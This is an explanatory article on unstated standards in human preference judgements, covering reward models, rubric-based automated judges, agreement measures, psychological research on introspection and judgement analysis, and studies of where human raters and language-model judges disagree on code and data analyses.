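# Unstated standards in human preference judgements, and whether automated judges can learn them

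## What is an unstated standard?

An unstated standard is a criterion, or a weight on a criterion, that systematically affects people's judgements but is absent from the instructions or list of criteria they were given. People who build and test language models constantly ask raters which of two outputs is better, such as two answers to a question, two patches for the same bug, or two research proposals. The raters usually get written instructions, and often a list of criteria, but their choices also depend on unstated standards. These can be bad standards, such as a reliable preference for confident answers over correct ones. Unstated standards now matter in practice because programs do much of this grading and often disagree with people. Some of these disagreements arise because the program lacks a standard that people apply, while others have more mundane causes.

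Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The grader's list gives one point each for a method that works, a warning that hot water shrinks wool, and staying under eighty words. Answer A gives a working method and the warning but runs to 120 words. Answer B gives a working method in forty words but leaves out the warning. Both score two out of three, but Anna reads them and picks A without hesitating.

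The list may lack a criterion. Answer A gives the steps in the order in which Anna would do them at the sink, answer B mentions the first step last, and no item on the list concerns order. Or the items are fine and a weight is missing: the warning and the word limit earn a point each, while to Anna a shrunken jumper matters far more than twenty seconds of reading. Or Anna has a quirk. Answer B recommends vinegar, and she hates the smell. Or it was chance, and on another afternoon she would have picked B. (That she did not hesitate counts against this, though not decisively.)

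A missing criterion or a missing weight is an unstated standard if other people apply it too. A quirk is just as systematic but belongs to one person, and chance is not systematic at all. If chance decided Anna's choice, she may well switch when she sees the same pair again in a month. If thirty other people judge the pair, a quirk such as the dislike of vinegar mostly drops out, while a shared standard still affects their choices. To tell a missing criterion from a missing weight, someone has to edit the answers, in this case by putting B's steps in the right order and changing nothing else. If people then stop preferring A, the list lacked an item about order. If they still prefer A, the warning probably deserved more than one point.

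*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides preference slightly differently. It treats a preference as the sum of four parts: what a program can check, what words can describe, what people share although no written criterion captures it, and a remainder for noise and personal preference. An unstated standard may be hard to put into words, or people may just not have written it down yet.

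### How a choice becomes a number

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Nathan Lambert (2025), describes how developers collect preferences. A rater sees a prompt and two outputs, then marks a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The middle of a five-point scale means a tie, but some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep a preference pair, which is the two outputs with a label for the one the rater chose. Both outputs may be wrong, in which case the label marks the one the rater found less bad.

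The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that this reason is "generally not known—perhaps even to the assessors themselves".

Developers use preference pairs to train a reward model, which gives each output a numerical score, r. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to people's choices:

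P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the jumper answers score r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 also give 0.73. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable by lowering the average penalty over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person picked. In this example, it is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B.

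Nobody has to explain why A won. A reward model can learn to give higher scores to answers with steps in the right order, even if no list of standards mentions order. It can also learn Anna's dislike of vinegar if she labels much of the data. One of the formula's simplifications is that it produces a single score, which doesn't show the reason for the preference.

### Judges and rubrics

An automated judge is a program that scores outputs or picks the better of two. A reward model can do this job, but the usual judge is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions in a prompt. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. It lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. The judge must disregard the order and length of the answers and return a verdict of A, B or tie. The prompt includes no guidance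 for cases where the deeper answer is less relevant.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with or without weights, that a grader has to apply. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, want the criteria to be explicit, organised, independent of one another and separately checkable. In the most finely divided rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how such a rubric produces a score. For each criterion, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and that criterion alone, then decides whether the answer meets it. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. If the jumper list has weights of 3 for a working method, 3 for the warning and 1 for brevity, A wins by 6 to 4. The separate decisions also show where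 each answer lost points, which a bare choice between the two would not.

A rubric without weights may not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question "How can I get to campus?" One offers two ways of travelling and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends one way. The rubric's four criteria are two travel options, a mention of cost, a single recommendation, and a length of at most twelve words. Each answer meets two of them. If the options and the cost are weighted 0.35 each and the recommendation and the length 0.15 each, the longer answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. Both sets of weights fit the rubric as written, so a grader who names a winner has relied on something that isn't in the rubric.

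Gaps in a rubric mislead people as well as programs. For *RubricBench* (2026), a test of model-written rubrics, two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of answers. They picked the answer labelled better in the benchmark 92% of the time when using human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time when using model-written ones. Google's Gemini fell from 83% to 54% on the same task.

This matters more as people do less of the grading themselves, partly because of cost. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and a label from a language model less than a cent. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, uses language-model judges to grade its open-ended questions. The older options were human graders, who are expensive, and counts of overlapping words, which can lower a correct answer's score because it uses a synonym.

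Judges also supply the rewards in training. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but a long research report has no answer key, so a judge's rubric verdicts are used instead. In an experiment on science questions, Xie and colleagues trained a model with a small judge's rubric verdicts as the reward, and the model's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. Such training doesn't reward a model for meeting a standard that both the rubric and the judge lack.

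### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare a judge with a person is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they choose the same output. A judge that chose at random would agree with the person on about 50% of pairs, which is the chance level.

Automated judges should rarely be expected to agree perfectly with people, because people do not agree perfectly with one another. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 automated judges with the choices that developers had made while coding. They also had human annotators judge 30 examples each of code completions, coding chats and edits. The annotators' majority matched the original developer on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chats and 66.7% of edits. The samples are small, but a judge that matched the developer on 67% of edits would be doing about as well as the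 annotators' majority.

Annotators can also share a preference even when their agreement is low. *JudgmentBench* (2026) contains comparisons between outputs of higher and lower quality. Annotators chose the higher-quality output in 66.9% of cases, but two annotations of the same kind of comparison agreed only 55.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two people who each choose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, independently, will agree with probability 0.669² + 0.331², or about 56%. The low agreement is therefore roughly what a shared but noisy preference for quality would produce.

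Chance is not always 50%, either. In *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests for AI agents from records of their real use, human annotators passed only 16.7% of the responses. A judge that failed every response unread would agree with them 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at their usual rates but independently of the other. For the judge that fails everything, observed and expected agreement are both 0.833, so kappa is 0. If a judge matches a person on 70 pairs out of 100, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.7 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.4. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and negative when agreement is lower than expected by chance.

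In *TraceDance*, the panel of judges reached a kappa of 0.40 with people on 84 instances, while the two human annotators reached 0.31 with each other. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which can make a result look much weaker. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority verdict of three judges matched that of human experts on 69.2% of comparisons, but kappa was only 0.297. Together, these two figures imply that about 56% agreement would be expected by chance. With 100 samples, the margin of error is wide.

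AUC suits data that come as accepted and rejected cases instead of pairs, and judges that give scores instead of verdicts. It is the probability that a random accepted case scores higher than a random rejected one. Suppose three accepted patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two rejected patches score 0.6 and 0.2. Each accepted patch can be compared with each rejected one, which makes six comparisons. The accepted patch scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, however rare acceptance is.

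### What a judge misses and what it adds

None of these figures shows why a judge and a person disagree. The judge may miss a standard that people share, or it may have a bias that people do not. Both problems lower the agreement rate, but they need different fixes. For example, adding an item to the rubric will not stop a judge from favouring whichever answer comes first.

That bias is easy to detect because no standard of good code depends on the order in which candidates are shown. Mittal and colleagues showed the language-model judges every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with developers on 68.1% of the code completions for which it made the same choice both times. Its accuracy over all completions was 55.6%.

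A missed standard is harder to identify. One pair in the same data has two completions of a function called stockSpan, which counts for each day how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion writes out the starting case and the other leaves it implicit. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with stable choices preferred the implicit one. A single choice like this could be a quirk or chance. But across 500 completions, the judges gave explicitness and clarity systematically less weight than developers did, which is much better evidence that the judges missed a standard.

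Hou and colleagues' data contain examples of both. They used 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions to estimate how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning. When an answer's citation count rose by one standard deviation relative to its rival's, human researchers were 3.5 percentage points less likely to prefer it. The count had no significant effect on two of the judges, Gemma and Qwen, so they seem to miss something that people care about. The judges' prompt mentioned "appropriate use of citations" but did not say whether that meant many or few. Length had no significant effect on people, but both judges strongly preferred longer answers.

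Judges can add weights, too. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact result on every criterion and told them to declare a pair undecided whenever each answer won on at least one criterion. Without a reasoning step before the verdict, the models named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such pairs. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer after the two swapped positions, and that answer always won on more criteria, although the instructions expressly forbade counting criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But a rubric without weights has no rule for leaving such pairs undecided. When GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, graded actual answers under one, it failed to declare the trade-off it was relying on in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

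## Why do people judge by standards they do not state?

The most ordinary explanation is that nobody has time to write everything down. Whoever wrote the jumper list may have assumed that steps would come in order, just as they assumed the answer would be in English. The other explanations are a bigger problem for anyone who wants a program to apply the standard. Anna may recognise clear instructions without being able to say what makes them clear. She may give the wrong reason for her preference. Or she may have had no view on the order of steps until answer B annoyed her.

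### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell" and called such knowledge tacit. One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it. Tacit knowledge includes skills, such as riding a bicycle, and fine distinctions, such as telling a good answer from a slightly better one.

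Polanyi's phrase does not explain why people cannot tell what they know. The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), argues that the reasons differ. Some knowledge goes unsaid only because people keep secrets or do not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Published papers were not enough, and the laboratories that succeeded all had contact with people who already had a working laser. One of the electrical leads had to be short, and some builders had kept it short without knowing that it mattered. Once somebody noticed this, they could explain it to others in one sentence.

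For bodily skills, knowing the rule is not enough. A learner who memorises Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle will still fall off. The rule is that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

Collins makes his strongest claim about knowledge that a group holds collectively. Cycling in traffic requires a sense of when drivers will give way, which differs between cities and changes over the years. People pick it up by living in the city. Judgements of research proposals probably depend on a lot of this knowledge. Reviewers want originality, but what counts as original depends on what others in the field have done recently, so an idea that impressed reviewers in 2023 may seem unoriginal by 2026.

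Polanyi and Collins argue from cases, which do not show how much of people's preferences is hard to put into words.

### Being wrong about one's own reasons

Anna could also give a reason and be mistaken about it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewers asked whether position had influenced them, virtually everyone said no.

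Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by looking up the causes in memory. The weave of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If they are right, someone who was not there should be able to guess the reasons just as well as the person who made the choice.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having female students read a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: her looks, her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the student expected to meet her. The students rated how much they liked her and how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Their reports correlated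 0.94 with the details' actual effects for intelligence, but 0.14 for sympathy, 0.11 for flexibility and −0.31 for liking. Outsiders who had only a summary of the details guessed the effects about as accurately as the students reported them, and the two groups' answers correlated between 0.77 and 0.99.

These correlations are less solid than they look. Each compares group averages for five details, so it rests on only five points, and averages cannot show whether the students most swayed by a detail were aware of its influence. Critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that the students had some access to their reasons. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report.

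The stocking result is also open to doubt. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also suggest that shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and put off choosing the early ones. In that case position affected their choices only through a shopping habit, and shoppers who denied that it mattered were less mistaken than they seemed. Newell and Shanks's *Unconscious influences on decision making* reviews several bodies of research and concludes that poor tests of awareness have led psychologists to exaggerate unconscious influences in general.

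More recent experiments also suggest that people know more about their reasons than Nisbett and Wilson thought. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed on several attributes and then report how they had chosen. Across the five studies, the accuracy of these reports varied substantially between people, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

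Both sets of results can be right, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that people could sensibly use to choose, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would miss. A rater can probably report that accuracy matters to her but may not know how bullet points affect her judgement.

People can also sincerely explain a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed this in 2005 and called the effect choice blindness. Participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, received the photograph and explained their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of these swaps went unnoticed at the time, and some participants justified their choice with features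 that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations of real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity, emotionality or the other markers compared.

People may still have stable preferences. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the alterations. But when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the false number in only 3% of trials. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence, partly from people's pupils, that they detect some swaps without saying so. The effect also seems to depend on how firm the choice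 was, since *People confabulate with high confidence* links invented reasons to decisions with weak internal support. A rater's comment is therefore poor evidence of why she made a close call, but probably better evidence of why she made an easy one.

### Choosing differently after giving reasons

Asking people for reasons may also change their judgement. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) gave 49 students five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked between first and forty-fourth out of 45. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the tasters' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who only rated the jams.

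Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that some features of a jam are easier to describe than others, and that writing about a feature, such as lumps, makes a student give it more weight. The study was small, and students who disagree with expert tasters are not necessarily wrong about their own tastes. But if the explanation is right, a developer who makes raters justify every choice will get different choices, which favour criteria that are easy to name. The written reasons would then match the labels well, partly because writing them had influenced the labels.

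### Standards that form during grading

Sometimes people have no standard to state in advance because they have not yet needed one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine industry practitioners build automated checks for a language model's outputs. The suggested task was to extract names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool generated criteria, which the participants could edit. They then marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the checks that best matched their marks.

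In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine participants needed criteria to grade outputs but changed those criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Another participant, unsure what to do about hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

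People could also use the same words for different standards. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another meant that it should extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. The tool gave both people the same check, which tested for the hashtag character and so matched only the second person's grades.

Drift makes grades harder to interpret, because a person's first ten grades may follow different criteria from the next ten. Consistent grades can also mislead, since one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Drift does not always reveal what the person wanted all along. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have found a better statement of their standard, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage. Sessions of about an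 hour with nine people are enough to show that drift happens, but not how common it is or whether it stops after a few hundred outputs.

Paul Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when asked for it, in a way that depends on the task (cited in Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*). The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in 1971. Many people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but put a higher price on the second bet. They pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. Similarly, a rater could prefer answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B the higher score.

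People's preferences can be consistent enough for a model to learn and still have an arbitrary starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered much more, but nearly everyone offered more for the better wine than for the ordinary one. They called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness". Later replications have found smaller effects.

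### Recovering weights from judgements

If people's accounts of their standards are unreliable, an analyst can try to infer the standards from their judgements. Psychologists have done this for decades and call it judgement analysis. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who wanted to know "what is on the corn judge's mind".

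Suppose the maintainer of a software project gives four patches scores out of ten. The patch with good tests and clear code gets 9, the one with only good tests gets 6, the one with only clear code gets 5, and the one with neither gets 2. Good tests add 4 points and clear code adds 3, whether or not the patch has the other. If the project's guidelines mention only tests, an analyst could infer from her scores, without asking her, that clarity may be an unstated standard. Real judgements are noisier, so analysts collect dozens of them and use linear regression to find the weight for each feature, or cue, that together predict the scores most closely.

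The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds the truth that the judge is trying to predict. For the patches, this could be how little trouble each one causes over the following year. The analyst fits one set of weights to the judge's scores and another to the truth, using the same cues, and the lens model equation breaks her accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

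- r_a is achievement, the correlation between her judgements and the truth.
- R_s is consistency, the correlation between her judgements and the predictions of the model fitted to them.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the truth and the predictions of the model fitted to it.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high if she weights the cues as the truth does.
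- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained.

Suppose tests and clarity are uncorrelated and every variable is measured in standard deviations. Over many patches, the weights in the maintainer's scores are 0.64 for tests and 0.48 for clarity, and the weights in the truth are 0.36 for tests and 0.48 for clarity. Then R_s = √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8 and R_e = √(0.36² + 0.48²) = 0.6. Matching is G = (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.48) / (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.96. If C is 0, her accuracy is 0.96 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.46.

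Her fitted model would be more accurate than she is. It applies her weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × R_e, or about 0.58. She could beat it only if C were above 0.24, which would mean she was picking up something useful that the two cues leave out.

A positive C is therefore one possible sign of an unstated standard. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers. C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave people the cues and 0.13 when people had to find the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that people who found their own cues used information missing from the investigators' models. C can also be positive because the judgement and the truth both depend nonlinearly on a cue.

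Most preference judgements have no correct answer to compare them with, but another person's scores can take its place in the equation. G then measures whether the two people weight the listed cues alike, and C measures whether their judgements have anything in common beyond those cues.

### What the fitted models found

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether models of people's judgements are more accurate than the people themselves. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged from 861 patients' personality-test profiles whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements without using the actual diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist did, although the average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31. The average of all 29 psychologists'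 judgements had a higher correlation, 0.35, and modelling that average did not improve it, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a model removes.

Dawes showed that a model of an expert can make better predictions than the expert without having captured the expert's true standards. He compared models of judges with models whose weights were random except that each cue counted in the right direction. In one data set, people predicted students' grades with a correlation of 0.33, models of those people reached 0.50, and random weights averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, and they beat the models of the judges in all five data sets. Very different weights often give similar predictions, so a model can predict someone's judgements well and still be wrong about how much each criterion counts for them.

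Dawes argues that experts' skill lies in knowing what to look for. He cites a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did. This suggests that anyone learning from expert raters may gain more from the criteria they use than from how they weight those criteria.

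In later meta-analyses, people were fairly good but inconsistent judges. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.55, with matching at 0.81 and consistency at 0.80. Replacing people with models of their own judgements would have raised mean achievement to 0.64. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) excluded studies that gave people feedback as they went along. It found a mean achievement of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error and other artefacts. Experts did about as well as students.

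People can score low on consistency without being careless. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variation in someone's judgements into a systematic part, which the cues explain, and an unsystematic part, which they count as error. But if the maintainer cares about variable names and the analyst did not list them as a cue, their effect on her scores will look like error, however steadily she applies that standard. Having her score the same patches again would help distinguish an unlisted standard from carelessness, just as showing Anna the same pair again would.

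The weight people give each factor also depends on the question they are answering. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* fitted linear models to Irish family doctors' assessments of patients with back pain. The models explained 78% of the variation in judgements of current severity and 71% in judgements of future disability. The doctors gave more weight to present pain when judging current severity and to the patient's motivation when judging future disability. A rater who is told only to pick the "better" answer has to decide for herself what question she is answering, and her weights will depend on what she decides.

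### Do stated weights match fitted ones?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* sums up several decades of research as showing that people have real but partial insight into how much weight they give different attributes, and that the degree of insight depends on how researchers measure it. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), which studies whether language models can report their own weights, cites Morris and colleagues for the highest correlation observed between people's reported and actual weights, about 0.80. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) found that people were generally good at saying which attributes had driven their decisions about who should receive a service, except that they overstated their reliance on health, mostly when the service was a life-saving device.

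A mismatch between the standards people describe and those inferred from their choices does not prove that they lack insight. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such research compares two reconstructions, one from the person's choices and one from the person's description, and that either can be wrong. Dawes's random weights illustrate how loosely choices can constrain the first reconstruction.

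In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's own study, the result depended on how the qualities were measured. They used data from 1,396 people who had said how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority did not favour responses that scored higher on a text measure of it, such as a count of relevant words or phrases, but they did favour responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. The priorities therefore referred to impressions and gave little information about which features of a text create them. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as the text measures were.

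Raters' specific complaints predicted how much weight they gave length, but their general priorities did not. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Asking a rater what was wrong with a particular answer may therefore reveal more about her standards than asking what she values.

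### Which standards could someone write down?

A standard that everyone took for granted is the easiest to recover. People usually think of writing it down only after they meet an outsider who does not share it or a program that breaks it.

When people are wrong about their reasons, pressing them for better explanations is unlikely to produce a written standard. An analyst can still write one by inferring the standard from their choices, putting it into words and checking the words against new choices. People can then learn from the result. Doherty and colleagues report that showing people the weights behind their own judgements helps them learn complex tasks much more than telling them the outcomes does. The jam study suggests that raters should choose first and explain afterwards, or leave the explaining to someone else.

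With criteria drift, people can also write a list of their standards, but only after grading some outputs, and the list covers only the kinds of output they have already seen. A new model will make new mistakes, so nobody can finish the list in advance, even though each addition may be easy to state.

Constructed preferences are harder to deal with, because there may be no earlier standard to discover. If raters favour A in a comparison but B when they give scores, more careful questioning will not reveal which one they really preferred. Someone can still decide to go by the comparisons and write a rule to match, but that person is then setting a standard rather than discovering one.

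The best reason to think that some standards will never be fully written down is that they depend on collective knowledge. Reviewers could describe what counts as original this year, but current members of the field would have to keep updating the description, and they would need the same unwritten knowledge to apply it. Perceptual skill is hard to put into words for a different reason, since a description of a face leaves out most of what people use to recognise it. A program may still be able to learn such a skill. Face-recognition software learns from labelled photographs, without anyone describing the faces first.

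## Where do people and automated judges disagree?

The best-documented disagreements are about code. Developers constantly choose between pieces of code, and their tools can record the choices, so researchers can compare automated judges' choices with those of people who needed the code for their own work. Similar comparisons now exist for data analysis, expert reports, scientific answers and short stories.

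### Three kinds of coding work

Mittal and colleagues took 500 preference pairs from each of three settings. In the first, developers writing a program saw two possible completions and inserted one. In the second, developers asked a chatbot a programming question and picked the better of two replies. In the third, developers highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edited versions. The researchers then gave the same pairs to 13 automated judges.

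Their method, called TRACE, works backwards from the choices to the criteria:

1. GPT-4o reads a sample of pairs and describes how the outputs differ. Separately, three engineers judge 30 pairs from each setting and explain their choices. A language model merges all this into ten rubric items per setting.
2. GPT-5.1 scores every pair on every item: −1 if the first output is better in that respect, 1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is.
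3. A logistic regression finds the weights on the ten items that best predict the developers' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge.
4. The developers' weight on each item is subtracted from the judge's. A positive difference means that the judge cares more about the item than developers do.

The regression resembles the Bradley-Terry formula, with a weighted sum of item scores in place of the difference in reward:

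P(second output chosen) = sigmoid(b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀)

Here each s is the pair's score on an item and each b is the weight on that item. In the stockSpan pair, the completion that writes out the starting case scored better on "explicitness and clarity". The other scored better on "functional and logical alignment" because it included only what the function needed. Across all the completions, GPT-5's weight on explicitness was 0.50 lower than the developers' and its weight on alignment was 0.57 higher. If developers split evenly on pairs with this trade-off, a judge with GPT-5's weights would choose the minimal version about 75% of the time, since sigmoid(0.50 + 0.57) is roughly 0.75.

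| Setting | Best judge | Agreement with developers | Judges gave more weight than developers to | Judges gave less weight than developers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | Code explanation and clarity | Domain-specific detail and technical creativity |
| Edits | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | No item stood out as clearly | Explicitness and clarity |

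The best judges were therefore 6 to 18 points above chance. Even these figures overstate their accuracy, because they exclude every pair on which a judge's choice changed when the outputs swapped places. Training models specifically as judges did not reliably help. Skywork Critic scores 93.3% on RewardBench, a standard test for judges, but was only slightly better than chance on edits.

When Mittal and colleagues pooled the judges, eight of the 30 items showed a significant gap between people and judges. Individual judges could differ from people in opposite directions. On edits, DeepSeek-R1 gave explicitness much less weight than developers did, while Skywork Critic gave it more.

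Differences between weights can be misleading, because noise shrinks the weights. If developers choose carelessly, all their fitted weights move towards zero, and a more consistent judge will seem to weight everything more heavily. But noise alone cannot easily explain why a judge puts too much weight on one valued item and too little on another, as GPT-5 does on completions.

A bigger worry is that GPT-5.1 did the scoring. Its scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.91 between repeated runs, but "explicitness" here means whatever GPT-5.1 scores as explicit. If developers were responding to something else that tends to come with explicit code, the regression would attribute the effect to explicitness. The completions also include only cases in which the developer took the second suggestion, since people who accept the first may never have read the second. This filter is sensible, but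 it selects for developers who compare their options.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that developers were considering more than the code on the screen, such as their team's conventions. If so, an automated judge might give clarity as much weight as the developers do and still be unable to predict what their colleagues would find clear.

### Charts and statistics

Automated judges and people also disagree about which of two data analyses is better. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where people upload a dataset and a question, receive complete analyses from two AI agents, and vote for one without knowing which models produced them. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 people in four months. Three language models judged 500 of the same pairs. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the human vote on 66.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2%.

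To investigate the other third, Sun and colleagues counted how often people and the judges chose the analysis with more of some feature. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges, and the one with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 57.6%. The judges more often chose analyses in which the agent had made more tool calls, such as running a script (67.9% to 60.6%), or had produced more files. People and the judges hardly differed on the number of words or tables, so people were not simply choosing whatever was longer.

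The preference for more pages is probably a preference for charts, which take up space. A regression on all the votes controlled for the competing models and eight other features. It found that an increase of one standard deviation in the relative number of figures multiplied a report's odds of winning by 1.68, while extra pages had no clear effect.

The exact gaps may not hold for the whole website. Across all 2,038 votes, the report with more pages won 50.4% of the time and the one with more figures won 57.2%, far below the rates in the 500 pairs. A random sample would be very unlikely to differ that much by chance, so the 500 pairs must differ from the rest in some way. The comparison between people and judges is still fair for those pairs, because both judged the same ones.

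People and automated judges differed most on 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the three judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. This is weaker evidence of a difference than these percentages suggest, because the sample is small and the judges themselves had decided which report was more correct, so they were already likely to choose it.

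One disagreement was over a survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen, such as a patient's relapse. Such data are usually incomplete because some patients have not relapsed by the time the study ends. All three judges preferred the report by GPT-5.6 Terra. Two explained that it allowed for the incomplete cases and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. The user chose the other report, which had better charts.

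If the judges were right about the statistics, the user more likely missed the flaw than noticed it and decided that the charts mattered more. Users who gave reasons for their votes mentioned accuracy more often than charts (48.5% to 31.8%), which suggests that many care about correctness, but checking it takes expertise and time. A vote looks the same whether the user gave accuracy little weight or missed the error.

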